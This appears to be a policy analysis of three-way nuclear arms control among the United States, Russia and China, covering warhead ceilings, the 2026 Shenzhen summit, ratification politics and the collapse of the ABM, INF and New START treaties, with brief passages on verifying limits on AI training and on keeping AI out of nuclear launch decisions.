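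Opponents of an agreement can exploit any remaining uncertainty about compliance. During the debate over a complete nuclear test ban, they pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but the country would have had to dig the cavity in suitable rock, contain the explosion and hide the other signs of a test. Opponents of a limit on AI will be able to make a similar argument about hidden data centres. A fair assessment would estimate how large a violation could escape notice, for how long, and how much the violator would gain.

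Speed matters more for AI than it did for missiles. If inspectors discover an illegal missile, the other side can respond before there are many more. But a developer may already have copied a model to a dozen places by the time inspectors discover an illegal training run, even if they find it only a week after it ends. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

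He also recommends that experts from rival countries test the methods together before their governments negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban and developed many of the ideas behind its monitoring system, but the work took two decades. Daley suggests short, repeated trials instead, which national laboratories or unofficial groups could begin separately. In a first trial, the organisers could put power meters on a working data centre, have one team try to hide a training run from another, and publish how often the attempts succeeded.

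## Bringing the United States, Russia and China into negotiations

Scientists can test monitoring methods without a treaty, but only governments can agree to let others monitor them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had arsenals of similar size, negotiated most of the world's nuclear limits. Washington no longer wants limits that bind only the United States and Russia while China's arsenal grows. Beijing resists limits while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and Moscow wants to discuss missile defence and British and French nuclear weapons.

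### The arithmetic of three arsenals

At the start of 2026, nine countries had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles, excluding retired warheads, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), an estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400.

The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads. It deploys around 1,770, roughly as many as Russia does (ExchangeMonitor, *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says*, 2026), and keeps about 1,930 in reserve (The Washington Times, 2026). China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The Chinese figure is the least certain because Beijing publishes no numbers.

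The table shows what three possible equal ceilings on stockpiles would mean for each country.

| Ceiling for each country | United States (3,700 now) | Russia (4,400 now) | China (600 now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | No change | Cut 700 | May add 3,100 |
| 1,550 | Cut 2,150 | Cut 2,850 | May add 950 |
| 600 | Cut 3,100 | Cut 3,800 | No change |

A high ceiling would let China increase its arsenal sixfold with American and Russian consent. A low one would require the United States and Russia to give up more than 80 per cent of their warheads, which neither has offered to do. Under the ceiling in the middle row, Washington and Moscow would have to cut by more than half, while China could still more than double its arsenal.

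New START avoided some of these difficulties by limiting only deployed strategic warheads, but that would not work well with China, which is thought to keep most of its warheads in storage. Russia also stores its shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it has about ten times as many of these as the United States. The weapons that worry Washington most are therefore mostly in storage, and counting them would require access that New START did not give inspectors.

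A third country also makes parity harder to define. If American planners want as many deployed warheads as Russia, plus 500 for China, and Russian planners want to match the United States, no pair of numbers satisfies both countries. Starting from 1,770 each, the United States would go up to 2,270, Russia would follow, and the United States would then need 2,770. China would compare its 600 warheads with the entire American force, because American crews could quickly retarget missiles meant for Russia.

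Americans who favor a larger force argue that a war with one rival must not leave the country unable to deter the other. How many extra warheads this takes depends on their purpose. To retaliate, the United States needs only enough warheads that would survive an attack, and its submarines already carry hundreds. If it also plans for counterforce, meaning strikes on a rival's nuclear forces, it needs more warheads whenever a rival adds targets. China has built more than 300 new missile silos in recent years, and aiming two warheads at each would take more than 600. The United States could accept three-way limits much more easily if it planned only for retaliation, but many American strategists think that counterforce would limit the damage in a war and that it reassures allies.

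Even if the United States, Russia and China accepted equal limits, any two of them working together would outnumber the third two to one. This worries the United States most, because Russia and China are partners. Russia has a similar concern about NATO.

### What each government demands

Washington's main demand is that China take part. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has said that real arms control in this century is impossible without China, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The Pentagon has projected that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If a treaty held American and Russian numbers steady in the meantime, the United States would have to deter two large arsenals with a force designed mainly for one. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026) reports that some American politicians opposed keeping New START's limits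 for this reason.

The concern is reasonable, but making Chinese participation a condition lets Beijing block limits on Russia. So far the United States has obtained limits on neither country. Washington may also be flexible about the condition. According to the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in June 2026 that Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of strategic stability with Russia alone.

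Ryabkov said in the same remarks that a full dialogue would require a change in American policy towards Russia. Moscow also wants missile defence on the agenda. Putin and Xi repeated their objection to Golden Dome when they met in May. Russia has a strong argument here, because it cannot judge how many missiles it needs without knowing how many the United States could intercept.

Russia also demands that arms control include Britain and France, which together have roughly 500 warheads. In Russia's view, these warheads belong to American allies and would strike the same targets as American ones. If a treaty allowed Russia 1,550 warheads and the three NATO powers 1,550 together, the United States would have room for only about 1,050. Britain and France reply that their forces are independent and already small, and that proportional cuts could leave them unable to keep a submarine on patrol.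 The Soviet Union made the same demand in the 1980s but dropped it before signing the INF Treaty. Russia may therefore be using the issue partly to bargain, although its demand also mirrors the American one about China.

China wants the larger nuclear powers to cut their arsenals first. In October 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called on the state with the largest arsenal to make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He evidently meant the United States, since he criticised its ambition to have the world's most "robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent". He did not mention Russia, though Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has the largest stockpile.

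Beijing has also proposed that nuclear powers promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made this promise on its own since 1964. It would require the United States to give up the threat to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack overwhelmed an ally. Li complained about a non-nuclear state, clearly Japan, where some people openly favour acquiring nuclear weapons. An American no-first-use promise might strengthen their case.

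China's political conditions are broader. Its embassy in Washington said in October that arms control talks were possible if the United States respected China's key interests. In practice, these include Taiwan and probably American alliances in Asia, which the US government sees as a response to China's growing power.

### Chinese reasoning about secrecy and new technology

Americans often ask China to begin by disclosing how many weapons it has and plans to build. This is a risky first step for a country with a small arsenal. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear strategist, argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China had long relied on its enemies' doubts about whether they could find and destroy all its weapons. By this reasoning, disclosure makes more sense after the other side has reduced its ability to strike first. The argument is weaker now that China has hundreds of new silos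 that anyone can see on satellite images, but it still applies to China's truck-mounted missiles.

In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai writes that Beijing blames the dangers of emerging technologies on the unilateral behaviour of particular countries rather than on the technologies themselves. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 was the first of its kind to devote a chapter to security in space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang expects China to be more active in negotiations on these subjects.

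American companies worry Chinese strategists too. Jiang notes that SpaceX plans to launch 40,000 satellites for its Starlink network, while China has fewer than 1,000 satellites in orbit. He fears that Starlink satellites could carry interceptors or jammers, or damage Chinese spacecraft by colliding with them. His paper gives no evidence that they carry such weapons, but China has no agreed way to check, and American assurances would not be enough.

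Jiang reports that some Chinese experts also see a no-first-use policy as a partial answer to AI. A government that never intends to fire first can have a simpler command system and take longer to decide, so it has less need for fast software. This would work only if its weapons could survive an attack, and Washington cannot verify what Beijing would do in a war. Still, the argument gives the two countries something to discuss besides warhead numbers.

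### Talks before Shenzhen

The United States and Russia met three times for a strategic stability dialogue under President Biden, but the United States broke it off after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. According to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China chose not to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

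The break shows how hard Beijing's political conditions can be to meet. American law commits the government to making defensive arms available to Taiwan, so no administration could easily promise to stop. But the condition is not absolute, since Chinese and American officials met quietly again in 2026 on the sidelines of larger gatherings.

One of those gatherings was the "P5 process", informal talks that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held since 2010. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that officials from the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. France, which chairs the process, wanted to discuss strategic risks, a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons, the nuclear test ban, and future talks on strategic stability. None of the five governments has publicly described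 the meeting.

The process includes every country that Washington and Moscow want in the talks. It also lets officials explain their doctrines without committing themselves. But the meetings are infrequent, leaders never attend, and the Arms Control Association finds that the process has produced no tangible results on arms control. Five powers also have ten bilateral relationships to manage, compared with three among three powers.

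A dispute about nuclear testing shows how easily these contacts go wrong. The United States accuses China of conducting a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of conventional explosive in June 2020. In May 2026, the United States joined Britain and France in proposing that the five powers discuss better ways to detect tests of any size. In early October, CNN reported that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had suggested visits between nuclear weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that suggestion.

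On 8 October, Christopher Yeaw, the US official responsible for arms control, repeated the accusation at a public event at the UN. Several diplomats called his presentation confrontational. The accusation deserves investigation if it is well founded, but China had little reason to offer access to a government that had just publicly declared it guilty.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump raised the idea of three-way talks when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House said he had "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations", but Arms Control Today's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) points out that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention this. On 19 November, Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries had met face to face as a group.

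The presidents of the United States, Russia and China issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. The first three points deal with reforming the UN, supplying more fuel, and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

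The presidents set no date, place or agenda for this dialogue. They did not mention limits on arsenals, missile defence or AI, or name any step to reduce risk, such as a hotline or notice of missile launches. The sentence about nuclear war dates from a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022 and also said they wanted to make progress on disarmament, which the Shenzhen text leaves out. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

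Xi's own remarks may be more informative. He said that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", which is long-standing Chinese policy. But he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, as Arms Control Today pointed out. He also called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" among the three countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). In the same speech, he warned them not to challenge one another's red lines.

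Xi may have left out the condition because he was willing to discuss nuclear risks before any cuts, or simply because he was hosting the meeting. Li had repeated it only a month earlier. Trump's account also suggests that China still makes the demand in private. He told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons.

If that account is accurate, China may be asking for a smaller US cut than it did before. In 2020, a senior Chinese official said that China would join talks if the United States reduced its arsenal to the size of China's, which would now mean a cut of about 3,100 warheads. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700, almost three times China's total. However, Beijing has not confirmed the figure, and Trump may have presented a rhetorical question as an offer.

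The next day, Trump presented China's promise to join talks on nuclear risks as a first, according to IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026). The three-way format would be new, but China had long discussed similar subjects with both countries in the P5 process. Trump also predicted that China could catch up with the United States within ten years. China would have to add about 310 warheads a year to do so, roughly three times the pace the Pentagon's projection implies.

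Russia was less enthusiastic. Also on 20 November, Ryabkov said that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, although the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant also quoted him as saying that it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing. On 25 November, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work begun in Shenzhen but had not scheduled three-way consultations, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. By early December, none of the three governments had announced a first session.

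### Obstacles at home

An American president needs two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party is close to that number, so any treaty needs support from both. In 1979, President Carter signed the SALT II strategic arms treaty, but he asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

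Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that presidents with a dovish reputation have to make more concessions than hawks do to win Senate approval of arms control agreements. A hawkish president can more easily persuade sceptics that an agreement is safe. Senators who distrust a dove's judgement can demand spending on weapons in return for their votes. When President Obama was seeking approval of New START, for example, he promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

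Trump might therefore have an advantage in winning Republican votes for a treaty, while Democrats have usually supported arms control. But the Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, and the Democrats' Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". Democrats who think Trump is too friendly to Putin might oppose a treaty they would have accepted from someone else. Trump himself told reporters that he would find it difficult as president to agree to halve the American arsenal. Half the arsenal is slightly less than the 2,000 weapons he says China has asked for.

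Presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. In 1972, Congress approved the SALT I limits on missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make a political promise without a vote, but the next president can drop it just as easily, so rivals may offer less in return.

The legislatures in Moscow and Beijing are unlikely to reject an agreement that Putin or Xi wants. But the Russian and Chinese armed forces would lose weapons or secrecy under an agreement, and they can resist it because they control much of the information that negotiators need. The US armed services also have programmes to protect. The Navy, for example, is planning a class of battleships that would carry nuclear cruise missiles, and a limit on those missiles would weaken the argument for building the ships.

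Private companies own much of the newer technology, so a government may promise restraint that it cannot deliver alone. Jiang points out that Musk could decide, for personal or business reasons, whether Ukraine receives Starlink's services. Under the Outer Space Treaty, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, so the United States could be legally responsible for a decision by SpaceX. A workable agreement on space or AI would need matching domestic rules, and the companies would probably lobby to shape them. Chinese companies have less freedom to defy their government, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell a commercial project from a military one.

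### Separate deals and unequal limits

The three countries do not have to sign the same treaty. The United States and Russia could negotiate a successor to New START while Washington and Beijing worked on crisis communications and AI, for which they have already planned a dialogue. Each pair could then deal with its most urgent problem, and a US-Russian treaty would not have to wait until China was ready to accept a ceiling. The main drawback for Washington is that a limit agreed with Moscow would also restrict the weapons available against China. The treaty could therefore require both sides to review their ceilings if China's arsenal passed an agreed size, although they would have to rely on estimates of that arsenal.

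Another possibility is a three-way agreement with different limits for each country. The last column of the table shows how many Russian and Chinese warheads the United States would face for each of its own. That column excludes British and French warheads.

| Proposal | United States | Russia | China | Russian and Chinese warheads per American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present stockpiles, or a freeze | 3,700 | 4,400 | 600 | 1.35 |
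| United States cuts 2,000 and China stops building | 1,700 | 4,400 | 600 | 2.9 |
| Russia also cuts to 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 600 | 1.35 |
| Equal ceilings of 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 2 |
| Unequal ceilings | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.33 |

The request Trump attributes to China would be hard for the United States to accept alone, but if Russia also reduced to 1,700, the ratio would be the same as it is today. Equal ceilings would serve the United States worse than unequal ones if China built up to its limit. Under the limits in the last row, Washington and Moscow would make moderate cuts, while China could expand its arsenal by up to two-thirds.

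Beijing might see unequal ceilings as a permanent mark of inferiority, as many Japanese officers saw the naval ratio of 1922. It would also have to let others count its warheads. Since China can already expand its arsenal without a treaty, it would want more than room to grow in exchange, most likely a limit on missile defence. American senators might object too. When Congress approved SALT I, it asked that future treaties not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The unequal ceilings would meet that standard if the United States were compared with Russia or China alone, but not with the two combined.

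The Arms Control Association proposes that all five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers, while the United States and Russia resume talks on a new framework. A freeze would stop the build-up during the talks. It would disadvantage China the most, because China is expanding fastest and would be left with less than a sixth of the American stockpile. It would also restrict American plans to put more warheads on existing missiles.

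### Parallel pledges and rules without numbers

The three governments could also announce matching restraints without negotiating a written agreement. Washington and Moscow might each promise not to deploy more warheads than they do now, and Beijing might promise to build no more silos. Each would then watch what the others did before going further. These pledges would not need a Senate vote, and China could describe its own as a voluntary extension of existing policy. But a promise about warheads in storage would be almost impossible to check. The silo pledge is the most practical because satellites can detect construction within months.

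In *Three arms control proposals for post-New START world*, Joseph Rodgers and Doreen Horschig (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that treaties to reduce arsenals are unlikely to return and that a build-up by all three powers is almost inevitable in the near term. For now, they recommend three narrower agreements rather than limits on the number of weapons.

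The first proposal is a new, verifiable agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of space. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites that every country uses, including the attacker's own. The Outer Space Treaty already bans such weapons, so the three countries would give up nothing they may legally have. But Russia denies American accusations that it is developing one, and verification would require looking inside its satellites. Russia also has fewer commercial satellites to lose than the United States or China, so China may be better placed than the United States to press Russia on this.

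The second proposal concerns nuclear tests. The test ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and governments disagree about whether some very small experiments break it. Rodgers and Horschig suggest that the five recognised nuclear powers form a working group to agree on definitions and ways of reporting, which would not require a new treaty. The group would address a dispute that is already damaging relations. It would also help show whether Washington wants its accusation against China resolved or mainly wants a justification for resuming its own tests, which Trump has threatened to do "on an equal basis" with other countries.

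Their third proposal is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. They call this "an easy win", since the United States, China, Britain and France have already endorsed human control of launch decisions. Russia has resisted, saying nobody could verify how a command system uses AI. Russia is right about that, but it could still make the promise without inspections, as the other four have.

None of these proposals depends on how many warheads each country has, so they avoid the problem of balancing three arsenals, but they also would not limit the build-up. Rodgers and Horschig may be too quick to treat that build-up as settled. Governments have not yet built most of the extra warheads, and a country gives up less by accepting a limit before it has paid for the weapons than afterwards.

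Jiang also proposes that the United States and China promise not to deploy uncrewed craft with nuclear weapons in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult others about a worldwide ban. Neither country is known to deploy such craft, so neither would have to give up much to agree. Russia could join later, but it would have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone it has been developing, and would probably ask for limits on missile defence in return.

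## Keeping an agreement in force

Three arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have ended since 2002: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START. Disputes over all three involved weapons technology, but political decisions did more to end the treaties. Better drafting could have settled some of the technical arguments, though it probably would not have saved any of them.

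### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of May 1972 let each country defend two areas against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area, so each side could protect its capital or a group of missile silos but not the whole country. The treaty also banned testing interceptor systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and it had no expiry date.

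The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived serious strain in the 1980s. President Reagan announced research into a nationwide missile defence in 1983, and his administration later argued that the treaty allowed space tests of weapons based on new physical principles, such as lasers. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

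The next dispute was over defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty permitted but did not define. After four years of talks, the two governments agreed in 1997 that such systems would be legal if their test targets flew no faster than five kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. President Clinton never sent the agreement to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed it, so it never took effect.

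In August 1998, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. Clinton's officials then asked Moscow to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that the United States could defend all its territory against a small attack, and Moscow refused. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He said the treaty prevented the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and small hostile states, and that Russia was no longer an enemy. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. He later became much more critical.

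Better interceptors gave Washington a reason to want changes to the ABM Treaty but did not force it to leave when it did. The first ones did not go into silos in Alaska until 2004. An amendment allowing a small number there would have met the stated need, if Moscow had accepted it and the Bush administration had wanted to keep any limits.

Moscow had tried to protect the ABM Treaty by declaring that an American withdrawal from it would justify a Soviet withdrawal from START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. When the United States did withdraw, the Arms Control Association notes, Russia stayed in START I and negotiated a further treaty. However, it abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

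### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty did not limit similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned.

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile grew out of the exemption for ships, which let a country test a naval cruise missile on land from a fixed launcher. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to ranges well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to ranges under 500 kilometres. Each set of tests might have looked legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

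The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and the treaty's commission failed to resolve the matter in 2016 and 2017. Russia maintained that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away because a display could not prove the range. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

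Later events supported parts of both accounts. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same family of launcher it used in Romania, although the Pentagon said the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment to fire one. In 2025 a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that a 9M729 fired by Russia had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if true, means the American accusation was correct. Kristensen and Korda report that debris found in early 2026 confirmed Russia's use of the missile in Ukraine.

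New technology had little to do with this, because ground-launched cruise missiles of this range had existed for decades and the treaty clearly banned them. Both governments disliked being the only major powers under the ban. Russian officials had complained since the 2000s that neighbouring countries could build such missiles, and Trump pointed to China's large force of them. Inspections after 2001 might have exposed the problem earlier, but they would not have brought China into the treaty.

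### New START

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. A third limit capped the total number of launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, at 800, which made it harder to keep empty launchers ready for a sudden expansion.

New START nearly expired in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump offered a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, two days before the deadline.

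Inspections under the treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future talks include British and French weapons. A month later, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing all information under the treaty (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States stopped sending its own data in response.

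Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and it seems to have largely done so. The State Department found no large-scale violation in 2024, but thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

Russia attributed the suspension to the war in Ukraine. Technology mattered more in the American decision not to seek a replacement quickly, because some new Russian weapons fell outside the treaty. But American officials gave at least as much weight to China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

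### Putin's offer

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired, without inspections. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but Russia's foreign ministry said on 4 February 2026 that Washington had still not formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired the next day. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Christopher Yeaw, the U.S. official responsible for arms control, later rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal".

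Officials had also discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, according to Axios. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but Washington did not.

Thomas DiNanno, Yeaw's superior at the State Department, argued that the treaty left the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" because it did not limit Russia's shorter-range weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that generally favours stronger nuclear forces, defended the refusal. It pointed out that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so keeping its limits would have bound only the United States (NIPP, 2026).

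That last argument is weaker than it sounds, since Putin was offering to bind Russia too. Washington would have had to check his promise with satellites, which could miss a few extra warheads but would probably detect a large build-up. The United States could have added only relatively few missile warheads in one year, so it would have given up little by accepting. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, told senators that facing a Russian build-up while responding to China's would harm the United States. The better reason for refusing was that an agreement without China might have made Chinese participation look optional.

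Russia blames the United States for the treaty's end. In July 2026 its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had wanted to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning its stored warheads (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Neither account mentions that Russia had stopped inspections and data exchanges three years before the treaty expired.

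### Deployed forces since February 2026

Both countries could deploy many more warheads without building any. The table shows the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of what each could add.

| Force | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds | Days or weeks |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more warheads | 200 to 300 more | Months |
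| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more | About 400 more | Probably several years |

New START would not have prevented the fastest of these changes. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons the aircraft carried.

So far, Russia appears to have kept roughly to the old limits. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that it would do so as long as the United States did. Kristensen and Korda estimated in March that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on deployed missiles, slightly above the limit of 1,550 even before counting bombers, but they judged that it appeared to remain below the limits. The excess of about 3 per cent could easily be an error in an estimate made without official data. The last official figures were 1,549 for Russia in September 2022 and 1,419 for the United States in March 2023.

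*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1,370 American warheads were on missiles in February. The Air Force has said it could put several warheads on each land-based missile if the president ordered it, although TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* found that it was unclear how long this would take or how much it would cost.

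The navy's position is less certain. To comply with New START, it had disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, a total of 56. Refilling them with missiles carrying four or five warheads each would add 224 to 280 warheads. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the navy had already begun putting more missiles on some submarines. This is doubtful, because the $62 million Congress had provided was for reopening tubes only after 1 March, and the Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take months or years.

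Neither government appears to have announced an increase above the old limits by early December. In August, the Arms Control Association (2026) cited an NBC News report that a Pentagon review would put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces. That mission needs the most warheads, so the change would make an American increase less necessary. But Putin's offer covered only one year, and he is due to decide in 2027 whether to continue.

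### Why New START covered Avangard but not Poseidon

New START could accommodate some new technology, though some new Russian weapons never counted towards its limits. Russia's Avangard glider counted from the start, even though it entered service nine years after the treaty was signed. Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019.

| Weapon | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard glider | Yes | It flies on the SS-19, a missile the treaty listed |
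| Sarmat heavy missile | Yes | It is a new type of intercontinental ballistic missile |
| Kinzhal air-launched missile | No | The aircraft that carries it is not a heavy bomber |
| Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile | No | It is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber weapon |
| Poseidon underwater drone | No | It is neither a missile nor an aircraft |

The treaty's text, reproduced in NTI's *New START Treaty*, distinguishes new types from new kinds. A new type of intercontinental missile became subject to the treaty when it left the factory, without negotiation. If a country saw a new kind of strategic weapon emerging, it could only raise the question in the treaty's commission. The other side did not have to agree, and the weapon did not count toward the treaty's limits in the meantime.

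Avangard might have escaped the treaty's limits if Russia had designed a new rocket for it. The treaty defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight, which a glider does not do. Nobody had to settle the question because Russia used an old rocket that the treaty already listed.

The exemption of Poseidon and Burevestnik had little military effect while the treaty lasted. Kristensen and Korda did not think Poseidon was operational in March 2026, and Burevestnik's suspected launch site was still under construction. Russia plans three or four submarines for Poseidon, and the first two can reportedly carry six drones each. If every submarine can carry six, Russia would have 18 to 24 drones, equal to at most 1.6 per cent of its warhead limit. Counting them would barely have reduced the number of other warheads it could deploy. But the exemption gave American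 critics a strong argument, and DiNanno now wants any new agreement to include "novel and existing" Russian systems.

A future treaty could reverse the default by counting any nuclear weapon with a range above 5,500 kilometres unless both sides agreed to exempt it. But each government would have to accept limits on weapons it had not yet imagined and might want to build. Inspectors would also need new procedures for each new type of weapon.

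### Clauses that help a treaty adapt

Negotiators can make a treaty easier to update, but every method has a price.

| Tool | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative commission | Officials can settle disputes in private | Either side can stall or stay away |
| Clause on new weapons | Limits apply without a new treaty | Broad wording may catch weapons a country wants |
| Technical changes without ratification | Procedures can keep up with equipment | Legislators may suspect that officials are avoiding them |
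| Regular reviews | Both sides have to look at outdated rules | Opponents can reopen terms that were settled |
| Withdrawal notice | The other side has time to respond | A long notice period may tempt a government to cheat or suspend instead |
| Expiry date | Sceptics can accept a temporary limit | The treaty ends if leaders do nothing |

Commissions work best on problems that both governments want to solve. The ABM Treaty's commission agreed on how to dismantle old equipment in the 1970s and handled the long talks on shorter-range defences. The INF Treaty's commission could not get Russia to admit a violation or the United States to accept Russia's denial.

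New START's commission could change the treaty's detailed protocol without legislative approval, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Changes to inspection procedures could qualify, but adding Poseidon would have required a full amendment, approved by the US Senate and the Russian parliament. The Senate had approved the original treaty by only six votes more than the two-thirds it needed.

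The notice period for withdrawal should be long enough for the other side to protect itself. New START required three months, which is longer than it takes to load bombers but much shorter than it takes to rearm land-based missiles. The ABM and INF treaties required six months. Russia suspended New START instead of giving notice of withdrawal, although the treaty has no suspension clause. This let it avoid inspections while formally remaining a party. A future treaty could allow limited suspensions, such as a 90-day halt to inspections during a crisis while data exchanges continued. This would make a complete breakdown less likely but would also give governments a legitimate way to stop cooperating.

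Expiry dates are the riskiest of these tools when relations are poor. To leave the ABM and INF treaties, American presidents had to announce a decision and defend it. New START ended without any such decision, because its one permitted extension had run out. Without an expiry date, the treaty might have remained suspended, with its limits still legally binding. But a permanent treaty might have won fewer Senate votes in 2010.

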